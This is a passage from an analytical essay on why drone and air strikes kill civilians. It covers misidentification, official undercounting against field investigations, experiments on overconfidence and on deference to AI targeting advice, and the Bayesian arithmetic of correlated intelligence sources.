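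Counting casualties by aircraft also hides how drones and manned aircraft work together. In Uruzgan, a Predator crew misread the convoy, but helicopters fired the missiles, so a database sorted by the aircraft that fired would presumably list the strike under manned aircraft.

Lewis reconstructed the drone incidents in Afghanistan and found that the crews and image analysts had too little training in patterns of life and in telling civilians from combatants. Coordination between scattered teams was so complex that one person could know something that would have stopped the strike, but the others might not hear it. Crews also used small missiles to limit the damage. When the first one failed to kill the target, they fired again, sometimes hitting people who had come to help.

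For Yemen, *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records. Of 69 confirmed drone strikes, 19 (27.5%) killed civilians, compared with 8 of 107 other operations (7.5%). As in Afghanistan, drone strikes had the higher rate, but the Yemen comparison is much less reliable because "other" includes operations for which the Bureau could not identify the type of attack, and some of those were probably drone strikes. Reporters may also have looked harder at strikes that killed civilians, making them more likely to confirm that a drone was responsible. Lewis and Vavrichek call the comparison tentative. Zenko and Wolf put the difference between drones and manned aircraft at roughly thirty to one, but concede that no source of data on the subject is wholly reliable.

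### Mistaken for fighters, or never seen

Between 2006 and 2008 the US military tried to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but the number of incidents kept rising. Commanders had assumed that their forces were attacking valid targets and harming civilians nearby. In a 2018 CNA paper, Lewis instead attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. Troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Lewis and Vavrichek had earlier attributed the majority of incidents to misidentification, so the exact share is uncertain but clearly large. More accurate or smaller weapons would have done little to protect these victims, because the attackers meant to hit them.

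Lewis and Ilachinski built a finer classification from CNA's reviews of past incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They give the number as several thousand in one place and about 2,000 in another. They divide misidentification into misperception and misassociation. In a misperception, soldiers take a civilian for a threat because of how the person looks or behaves, as when farmers digging drainage ditches appear to be burying bombs. A misassociation occurs, for example, when a surveillance aircraft follows a fighter's car into traffic and ends up following a different car.

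They do not say how often each occurs. These frequencies would matter a good deal for judging data fusion, because more data affects misperceptions and misassociations differently. A second camera angle may show that the men with shovels are digging a ditch, but more surveillance after a swap does not help, as in the Takhar case.

The other half of the harm, which Lewis and Ilachinski class as collateral damage, involves no mistake about the target. In most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. People were inside a building that looked empty, or walked into view after the crew had zoomed in to fire. Sometimes the weapon missed or set off explosives stored nearby. A casualty rate that includes such deaths therefore overstates misidentification.

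Lewis and Ilachinski also criticise pattern-of-life assessments for covering a limited period in which civilian activity may not be visible. Analysts also tend to enter the known locations of threats but not those of civilians or aid groups, which biases the result towards finding a threat. For example, a building near three known Taliban houses would look less suspicious on a map that also showed the clinic next door. Militaries do not correct their collateral damage estimates against the actual effects of strikes, so a planner who is usually too optimistic has no routine way of finding out.

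### Civilians recorded as enemies

Misidentification also removes its victims from the record unless somebody else identifies the bodies.

Lewis and Vavrichek describe how this happened in July 2008 in Deh Bala, a district in eastern Afghanistan. US aircraft struck people the military believed were enemy combatants, and a spokesman immediately denied that any civilians had been harmed. Local people found and identified the bodies of a group who had been walking to a wedding, and a US inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. In Farah province in May 2009, Marines inspected the strikes close to their own position but not the bombed compounds in the village, which they thought were too dangerous to enter. Senior officers suggested that the Taliban had invented or caused the civilian deaths, until a US investigation confirmed dozens there too.

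In both cases, people on the ground supplied the correction. The US had few troops or contacts in Pakistan's tribal areas and relied mainly on aerial video to assess its strikes there, so Lewis and Vavrichek think it probably never had an accurate account of the harm.

Azmat Khan, a journalist, investigated civilian deaths by visiting places that the US had bombed. In an early project, she and a sociologist examined 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate that the Pentagon claimed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That implies a Pentagon rate of about one in 155. Because they started from strikes rather than complaints, they could calculate the share of strikes in that area that killed civilians, which few other studies of this war can do. Their rate still includes every kind of civilian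 death.

Khan then obtained the Pentagon's assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of them credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. It had interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. It regularly dismissed allegations because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too brief to be conclusive.

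According to these records, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the casualty sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of deaths and injuries. She had found the exact place and surviving witnesses for 35 of the credible cases. If the 17% is a share of those 35, it represents six strikes, which is too few for a firm estimate. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if investigators who rely on the attackers' video also adopt the attackers' beliefs. Lewis and a colleague had predicted such a gap in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, arguing that with few troops on the ground the military would systematically undercount misidentifications.

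In Khan's sample, misidentification was as frequent in strikes the military had planned far in advance as in hurried ones. One planned strike in East Mosul in January 2017, meant for a headquarters of foreign Islamic State fighters, hit three civilian homes and killed 16 people. Three Islamic State buildings down the street were not hit. The numbers are small, and planners may reserve the harder cases for longer study, but the comparison is still the best evidence from casualty records that time and preparation do not reliably prevent misidentification.

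In one example of the mechanism, from November 2016, a Special Operations task force had a report of an explosives factory in a village north of Raqqa. The task force saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. Two trucks left, passed Islamic State checkpoints and stopped at a building with a past link to the group. The task force bombed one of the trucks and saw secondary explosions. Based on the explosions and the bags, it received approval to bomb three buildings.

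A military review later found no ammonium nitrate. The "secondary explosions" were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of images suggested the site was a cotton gin. The task force had treated the explosions as independent confirmation of the evidence from the bags, but it had interpreted both in light of the original tip. The review accepted that two civilians had died, while online reports had put the number at nine. The task force continued to call the gin a legitimate target because the Islamic State controlled most of Syria's cotton.

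Official and outside counts of civilian deaths can differ widely. In Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, the military reported killing 85 fighters in July 2016 and later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, who had been sheltering in four houses on the edge of the hamlet. Residents said there had been no sign of the Islamic State near the houses. Drones had been overhead for weeks, which reassured the villagers because they assumed the Americans knew they were there.

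Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, read the same files and found that poor surveillance video repeatedly contributed to the deaths. Official records can also overstate American responsibility. The Intercept (2021) and Airwars checked a Pentagon report that accepted responsibility for 50 earlier deaths in 11 strikes and found that nine of the strikes were not American. The Pentagon's errors about whose aircraft attacked are a reason for some caution about its judgements of who was on the ground.

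### The "unknown" dead in Pakistan

For Pakistan there are no released files to compare with site visits, so researchers rely on two databases that count casualties from news reports. New America, a US think tank, uses international news agencies and a list of Pakistani and Western outlets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also uses leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations. Lewis and Vavrichek set their totals for 2004 to 2013 side by side, taking the lowest casualty figure in each database:

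| | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America | New America, counting "unknown" as civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of strikes that killed civilians | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Civilians killed per such strike | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

The second and third columns both use New America's database, which sorts the dead into militants, civilians and people of unknown status, with at least 198 people in the last group. Lewis and Vavrichek count those people as civilians because the law of war presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. This adds 43 strikes to the total and more than doubles the error rate, without any new information about the dead.

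The legal presumption governs how an attacker should act under doubt, but it is not evidence of who the dead were. If the press reports are otherwise right, the true figure could lie anywhere from 9%, if every unknown person was a fighter, to 20%, if each of the 43 extra strikes killed at least one civilian. It could also be higher than 20%, since reporters in the tribal areas often relied on intelligence officials for the claim that the dead were militants. If those officials counted military-age men as combatants by default, as the Obama administration did, both databases would list some civilians as militants.

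The match between the first and third columns is not confirmation, because the two databases draw on many of the same newspapers and their 75 strikes may not be the same ones. The Pakistani government's estimate, given to a UN investigator, is a better check because it does not depend on either database. The government had confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and considered another 200 people probable non-combatants, and officials thought both figures were likely too low.

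US officials claimed fewer civilian deaths than the Bureau recorded. John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in about ten months. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2013 that drone strikes typically killed a single-digit number of civilians each year. The Bureau's minimum estimate of civilian deaths averages about 42 a year for Pakistan alone.

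None of these percentages is a rate of misidentification. If half of the strikes that killed civilians in Pakistan involved a mistaken target, as in Afghanistan, the 20% would mean that about one strike in ten hit the wrong people. But the 20% is most likely to omit strikes in which everybody, including the reporters, mistook dead civilians for militants.

### Operation Haymaker

Leaked slides from Operation Haymaker show how the military's own labels could affect casualty records. In this campaign, US special operations forces hunted named individuals in north-eastern Afghanistan between January 2012 and February 2013. The military called the death or capture of the intended person a "jackpot" and labelled others who died "enemy killed in action". According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, air strikes had produced at most 35 jackpots and killed more than 200 other people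 by the end of the campaign.

The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* reports that US aircraft killed 155 people in one five-month period, 19 of them jackpots (intended targets). The slides put the success rate at 70%, calculated as jackpots divided by operations, which implies about 27 operations. This calculation leaves out the other 136 people killed, all of whom were recorded as enemies.

The Intercept concludes that almost nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. The figure is arithmetically right but easy to misread. Lawfare, a website on national security law, objects that it suggests the strikes hit entirely unknown people 90% of the time. A commander's armed bodyguards would also count as unintended targets, even if the attackers had correctly identified them as fighters. But the fact that the military labeled someone a fighter is not evidence that anyone had identified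 him as one, because Lawfare itself notes that the military applied the label to unknown men by default.

The positive predictive value of the campaign's targeting was 100% if all 136 were fighters and 12% if none were. The slides are consistent with either figure, so anyone who used them to test a classifier would mostly be measuring its agreement with the default label.

The 70% doesn't measure how often targets were correctly identified either. In the eight or so operations without a jackpot, the intended man may have escaped, or he may never have been there. A recorded jackpot can also be wrong if the intelligence behind it was wrong. NATO insisted that it had killed Muhammad Amin in Takhar, so by its own account the strike succeeded. This risk was widespread because, according to The Intercept, most drone strikes target a phone and use its SIM card to locate the person.

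### Did the rate fall?

Strikes in Pakistan became much less likely to kill civilians over time. In the Bureau's data, 64% of the few strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with 34% in 2008 and 2009 and about 13% from 2010. New America's figures for the same periods are 70%, 32% and 14% when all the unknown dead are counted as civilians, so the unknown category does not explain the decline.

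The cause is harder to establish, partly because the US was also moving from named targets to unnamed ones. Crews may have become more careful, or groups of armed men in remote places may have been easier to strike without killing families. More of the dead may also have been unnamed men whom officials described to reporters as militants. Interviews offer a partial check on press reports. A researcher who wrote in War on the Rocks interviewed 116 residents of the tribal belt, expecting to hear that drones killed more civilians than militants. Two-thirds supported the strikes, and those supporters said most strikes had killed only militants, though they acknowledged bad mistakes such as the bombing of a funeral in 2009. This makes a wholesale error in the databases less likely, but supporters of the strikes are not neutral witnesses, and a civilian casualty rate can't be calculated from 116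 interviews.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, attribute a fall in civilian deaths to the near-certainty standard. They used the Bureau's monthly figures and a regression discontinuity design, which fits a trend on each side of a date and measures the jump between them. Obama announced the standard in May 2013, but officials told them that it had taken effect 18 to 30 months earlier, so they set the date at July 2011. They estimate that the change prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, and that the share of the dead whom the Bureau did not list as civilians rose by about 20 percentage points. They also ran a simulation that randomly assigned the casualties of earlier strikes to later ones, and from it estimated that the standard saved 320 lives in total.

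The evidence for a sudden effect is weaker than it appears from these numbers. In the study's robust estimates, the fall in monthly deaths is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 or 0.14, depending on how many months the model includes). The researchers found no significant break when they looked at individual strikes. They chose July 2011 partly by running a statistical search for breaks in the same casualty data, which tends to favor finding a drop at that date. They had no comparison country because they judged the data for Afghanistan, the only plausible candidate, to be inadequate. The sharpest fall in the share of strikes that killed civilians came before 2011.

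Raman and colleagues consider the objection that the CIA may have run out of important targets, and answer that neither the number of strikes nor the number of dead combatants changed abruptly at the cutoff. This counts against a sudden shift in whom the CIA was attacking, but the test would not detect a gradual one. They also say that strikes came to kill only the intended targets. Their data cannot show this, because they measure the share of the dead whom press reports did not call civilians, and Haymaker shows how many of those people might not have been the intended target.

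The 2013 standard also applied in Yemen, where Lewis and Vavrichek found that the share of operations that killed civilians doubled between 2012 and the first half of 2014, though each such operation killed fewer people. The 2014 figures cover few strikes, and most targets in Yemen were vehicles, while most in Pakistan were buildings, so the rise does not prove that the standard failed. But the rise makes it hard to attribute the improvement in Pakistan to the standard alone.

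Bennett-Jones reports that the Bureau counted 371 strikes and between 416 and 953 civilian deaths in Pakistan before the May 2013 speech, and 42 strikes and between zero and six civilian deaths after it, none of them confirmed. The strike that killed the hostages Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto came after the speech, and the public did not learn of their deaths for three months.

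## Experiments on human judgement

Psychologists can track confidence and accuracy together by giving people information about a problem in stages and asking them, after each stage, for an answer and the probability that it is right. If confidence rises and accuracy does not, the extra information has produced false confidence. Casualty records do not allow this comparison because they do not show how sure the attackers were before each strike, or whether another day of video made them surer.

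### One patient in four parts

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 people read the file of a real patient, a 29-year-old veteran he called Joseph Kidd. Eight of the readers were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were undergraduates, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook that retells the study. The file came in four parts. After each part the readers answered the same 25 questions about how Kidd typically behaved and reacted. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

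| Part of the file | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Answers changed since the last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief introduction | 26% | 33% | n/a |
| 2. Childhood | 23% | 39% | 13.2 of 25 |
| 3. School and college | 28% | 46% | 11.4 of 25 |
| 4. Army service and after | 28% | 53% | 8.1 of 25 |

Reading three more parts of the file raised accuracy by about two percentage points and confidence by 20. The clinical psychologists did not do significantly better than the undergraduates. Readers changed fewer answers with each new part, which suggests that they were fitting new facts to the picture of Kidd they had already formed. This resembles the confirmation bias that the Air Force Inspector General blamed for the Kabul strike.

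One reasonable objection is that the file may not have contained the answers. If so, the flat accuracy shows little about whether people can use more information when it is relevant. Oskamp's readers still failed to notice that the new pages were not helping, and analysts watching a house for a fifth day need to be able to notice when further observation is not helping. A more serious weakness is that all 25 questions concerned one man. If Kidd was unusual, his case could have misled every reader in the same way.

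### Racehorses and football teams

The psychologist Paul Slovic ran a similar test on eight experienced horse-race handicappers in 1973. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, retold it for intelligence analysts in the agency's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). Slovic showed each handicapper a list of 88 facts that a racing chart might contain, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. Each man picked the 5 facts he would most want, then the top 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, using each of the four sets of facts.

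With five facts, the eight handicappers picked the winner about 17% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and their average confidence was about 19%, so they were close to calibrated. With 40 facts, their accuracy was still about 17%, but their confidence had passed 30%. As the facts accumulated, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three did not change, but all eight became more confident. If confidence had been as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of it rising in all eight would have been 1 in 256.

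The rise in confidence is fairly convincing even with only eight people, but that is too few to establish that accuracy stayed exactly flat. Slovic presented the work as a talk and did not publish it in a journal. Heuer's review of the field is also selective. He explains in the preface to the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that he chose the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts, which is sensible for a training text but doesn't show how many experiments came out differently.

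*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) is the best later test of the idea. In each of its three studies, judges' confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of these studies, in which college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing which schools were playing. This repeats Slovic's main finding with different experts and a different sport, though the claim is slightly weaker because it allows for a small rise in accuracy.

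Tsai and colleagues think that people run out of capacity to combine the facts and do not allow for this when judging how sure to be. Another possible explanation is statistical, that the later facts mostly repeat the earlier ones (see the section on combining sources). The difference matters for targeting because a computer might do better with the same 40 facts if the limit is human capacity, but nobody can do better if the last 35 repeat the first five.

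Extra information can also reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans predicted games from statistics such as each team's record. Those who also knew the teams' names were more confident and less accurate, apparently because they paid less attention to the statistics. In a round with real bets, they earned less money but still believed the names had helped them. The names were correct and relevant, but they reduced accuracy because they brought to mind a story about each team. A label such as "known Taliban village" could plausibly have the same effect.

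### When more information helps

These findings don't mean that analysts would be better off knowing less. Slovic's handicappers beat chance with five facts, and they could hardly have done so with none. In an experiment published in 1986, volunteers predicted uncertain quantities and gave a low and a high figure for each to show how unsure they were. With more information, their predictions became more accurate and their ranges became wider, so their overconfidence fell, which is nearly the reverse of Oskamp's result.

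*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* treats collecting too little information as a main cause of bad estimates. Volunteers could often choose how much information to collect before answering, and those who collected more tended to make better estimates.

The experiments probably differ in the kind of information they added. *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds, 2011) compared forecasts of English football matches by English students and by Turkish students who knew very little about English football. The Turkish students mostly chose the team or city they had heard of, and did about as well. Years of following the sport had therefore added little to what the club's fame already conveyed. For some matches the researchers also supplied the half-time score, which is a different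 kind of information because it bears directly on the result and nobody could have guessed it from the clubs' reputations. The nearest equivalent for a strike cell would be a witness who knows the man in the car, rather than another hour of video of the car.

Professional analysts have also forecast well in at least one large test. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at separating events that would occur from events that would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. When they erred, they were mostly underconfident, especially on harder questions and those more important for policy. Senior analysts separated the two kinds of event better than junior ones.

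Mandel and Barnes's findings are the strongest evidence against the idea that intelligence work inevitably breeds overconfidence, but they concern a different task. If an analyst forecasts that a government will fall within six months, everyone finds out whether it did. Weather forecasters, who are also well calibrated, learn the next day whether it rained. An analyst who marks a man as a courier may never learn whether he was one. Mandel and Barnes also had numerical probabilities to score, which the standard of "reasonable certainty" does not supply.

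### Advice from a machine

Targeting software adds another source, and its user has to decide how much weight to give it. Psychologists distinguish two errors in this decision: automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine that would have improved the decision.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an aircraft identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A "team member", described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the opinion was right.

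People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. The rate varied with their knowledge of AI, from 20% for those with the least background to a peak of 25% for those with a modest amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is an imperfect measure of bias, because some of those who changed were accepting correct advice. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 right out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so taking advice was not obviously a mistake.

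Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Since the AI was right in about half of those rounds, a fairer measure is how often people followed it when it was wrong. The paper's statistical model estimates this rate at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

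The gap held after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which were far higher among the cadets (77% correct against 52%). They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but concede that they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students before any training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because they seem to have included rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant's first answer. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 520 and 1,560 easy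 rounds with AI advice in total. If all of these were included, a cadet who identified the plane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to the AI.

Aversion to automation can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

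*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Its participants, 135 in a university laboratory and 423 online, played drone operators. They saw eight aerial images one after another for 0.65 seconds each, with each image marked as showing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire. The robot disagreed at random half the time. Participants were never told whether their answers were right.

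When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. In those cases accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The change in confidence matters even more for data fusion. Participants who heard the robot agree and kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 0–100 scale, although its agreement carried no information. People who think they have an independent second opinion should become more confident, and these participants had no way to find out that they did not have one.

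The participants who deferred to the robot rated it as more capable at the task than themselves, and most people would defer to a better-qualified colleague. But the robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and nothing they saw justified such a high rating. In an experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants had to name the terrorist in a group from scanning results. Essentially nobody picked person C without help, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had. When asked why, many said that an AI does not make mistakes.

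Military participants have been warier of AI advice. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises a study he ran with two colleagues on how Israeli military personnel decide whether to approve strikes. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. He found no automation bias. The study comprised two experiments with 2,015 people and used a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). However, press reports of very hasty reviews in Gaza suggest the opposite, and participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than officers on a long shift.

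The Israeli study measured whether participants approved strikes in a scenario, not whether they made correct identifications, so it cannot show whether distrust of the machine made decisions more accurate.

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labels what is on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The software made no significant difference to their choices. The scenes were fairly simple, and the researchers think that people who trust their own eyes may ignore the labels. A related article from the Australian Army Research Centre, *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, warns against assuming that people always give a machine's data some weight.

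People's initial confidence seems to explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. In Holbrook's laboratory, participants who gave in to the robot had started out 49% confident, and those who resisted had started at 66%. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers less often if they had done well in practice. This suggests that a strike cell crew with no idea who is in a car may accept whatever the software outputs, while a crew that has spent eight hours becoming convinced may dismiss output that contradicts its view and become more certain when the output matches it.

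### Whether a confidence label helps

The experiments give mixed support at best to the idea that software could prevent false confidence by showing how sure it is. Horowitz and Kahn described half of their advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and the other half as still in testing. Participants were a little under two percentage points more likely to switch for the well-tested adviser. The cadets responded far more strongly, switching almost twice as often for well-tested advisers as for the others.

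Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. In real life it would be, because a system that has passed more tests probably deserves more trust. But the researchers had randomised which advice was right, so the well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the rest. The cadets had no way to tell that the label they relied on was unrelated to accuracy. An officer who sees "92%" beside a target is in much the same position unless somebody has checked how often targets marked 92% turn out to be correct.

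Numerical scores have the same problem. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), a study of AI-assisted decisions outside the military, people who saw the AI's confidence agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers then tested three designs that also estimated how likely the person was to be correct in each case. Two significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice, and the third nearly did. None changed how often people accepted correct advice. With one of the two successful designs, people got 75% right, compared with 72% for people alone and 70% for the AI alone. Such designs need a record of how often each person is right on each kind of case, and strike cells have few cases with a confirmed answer.

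In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between approvals for human and machine intelligence, and the researchers concluded that explanations encourage more thoughtful evaluation. They may, but Oskamp's readers also became more comfortable with their answers as they received more detail. Without a correct answer to compare with, we cannot tell whether the explanations made people more thoughtful or only reassured them.

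### From volunteers to a strike cell

None of these experiments measured the accuracy of working drone analysts on real footage. The students and online volunteers who took part lacked the skill and responsibility of a strike cell, though the evidence suggests that skill only partly protects against these errors. Oskamp's psychologists did no better than undergraduates, and Slovic's handicappers made these errors despite being professionals who had seen the results of many races. The cadets did resist wrong advice better than civilians, which is evidence in favour of training.

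A sense of responsibility could make people either more or less willing to fire. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a game. The crew in Kabul believed that failing to fire might let a bomber reach the airport, so responsibility pushed them towards firing. Strike cells also work in teams with lawyers and outside analysts, while the volunteers worked alone, but in Uruzgan someone on the team had the right answer and the team did not pass it on.

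These experiments seem to understate the risk in pattern-of-life classification, because all the information in them was about the right subject. Every page Oskamp handed out was about Joseph Kidd, and every fact on Slovic's charts belonged to the right horse. In Takhar, analysts spent months adding accurate facts about one man to another man's file. Nobody has run Oskamp's experiment with facts about someone else mixed into the file, but people who grow more confident when given irrelevant facts seem unlikely to notice misplaced ones.

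The experiments also seem harsher than real strike decisions in two ways. Volunteers could at most choose among facts the researchers had prepared, whereas a strike cell can send someone to find out something new, such as who owns a phone. The machines in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave random advice that was right only about half the time, and any system worth fielding should do much better. Following a better system would usually be correct, so the rates at which volunteers followed random advice show how willing people are to defer, not how often an army would strike the wrong person.

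## The probability theory of combining sources

An analyst who knows how reliable the sources are and how far they depend on one another can calculate exactly how much each additional source should add to their confidence. The calculation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the updated probability of a hypothesis after new evidence.

### Six signals and one driving job

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. If one person in 1,000 is a target, the odds that a person picked at random is one are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the person is a target, divided by the probability of seeing it if the person is not. To update, multiply:

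new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person in 1,000 is a courier for an armed group, and every courier makes long drives, as does one in five other people. The likelihood ratio for long drives is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. Someone who makes long drives then has odds of 5 to 999 of being a courier, a probability of about 0.5%.

Further signals multiply the odds again if they are independent. Two signals are independent here if, among people of the same true status, those who show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other. Suppose the man also visits many houses, calls many numbers, keeps odd hours, loads sacks and often leaves the district, and each of these signals has a ratio of 5. Three signals bring the probability to 11%, four to 38% and five to 76%. All six multiply the odds by 15,625, which brings the probability to about 94%.

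Now suppose that one in five innocent people has a driving job that produces all six signals. Each signal still has a likelihood ratio of 5. But about 200 of the 999 innocent people now show all six, along with the one courier, so the probability that the man is a courier is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, the same as it would be with only one signal. An analyst who multiplied the six likelihood ratios would be assuming that only 0.06 innocent people per thousand show all six signals, which is too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

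Real signals mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. Joseph Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives how much a group of equally good, equally correlated sources is worth. If there are n sources and the correlation between each pair is ρ (rho), they carry the weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation is between the sources' judgements of people with the same true status. Two good sources will often agree simply because both are right, and that is harmless. The formula penalises them for going wrong together.

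Applied to the six signals, it gives these results:

| Correlation | Effective number of signals | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of being a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 15,625 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 625 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 125 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |

The formula assumes calibrated sources whose judgements follow a bell curve, so the exact percentages would differ for real signals. Still, the drop from 94% to 38% requires a correlation of only 0.1, which few analysts would notice.

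Adding sources does not solve the problem, because sources with correlation ρ can never carry more weight together than 1/ρ independent sources. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty sources are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than 2. This makes the statistical explanation of Slovic's racing experiment more plausible. If the facts on his charts had been correlated at 0.5, five of them would have been worth 1.7 independent facts, and all 40 just under 2.

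Joseph Kahn also gives an example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 70% and 80%. If they are independent, they reinforce each other and the combined probability is 88%. If they are correlated at 0.95, it is 76%, a compromise between them. In his simulations, multiplying the sources as if they were independent worked as well as any method when they were, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of sources rose. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging the probabilities did about as well as his full model.

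Measuring the correlations is hard. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed to learn the best way to combine sources grows exponentially with the number of sources, if they can depend on one another in any way. Six yes-or-no signals can occur in 64 combinations, and twenty in more than a million. If the sources are independent, the number of cases needed hardly depends on how many sources there are. Strike cells have few confirmed cases, so independence is a tempting assumption for them.

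### Whose phone it is

The calculations so far take for granted that the evidence concerns the man under the drone. Suppose the file on a phone's owner makes it 99% certain that the owner is a courier, and analysts are 90% sure that the man in the car is that owner. If he is somebody else, he is presumably no likelier to be a courier than anyone in the district, at 1 in 1,000. The probability that he is a courier is then

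0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.891

More evidence about the owner raises the 0.99 but not the 0.9. Raising the 0.99 to 0.999 gives a result of 89.9%, and raising it to 1 gives 90.01%. An army that required 95% could not reach that threshold by collecting more intercepts about the owner, however damning they were.

Each additional uncertain link lowers the cap on the result. The phone may not belong to the courier, it may not be in the car, and the drone may have lost the car in traffic and followed another. If each of these three links has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the cap is 86%. The Takhar analysts went wrong at the first link, the SIM card.

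Only evidence about a link, such as a recording of the caller's voice or a source who knows his face, can raise the cap. Watching the man can also help, though not if he is only loading sacks. He would have to do something that a courier would do and a stranger almost never would.

Forensic DNA evidence has the same weakness. A profile may match only one person in a billion, but if the laboratory mixes up samples once in 10,000 tests, a reported match multiplies the odds by about 10,000, not a billion.

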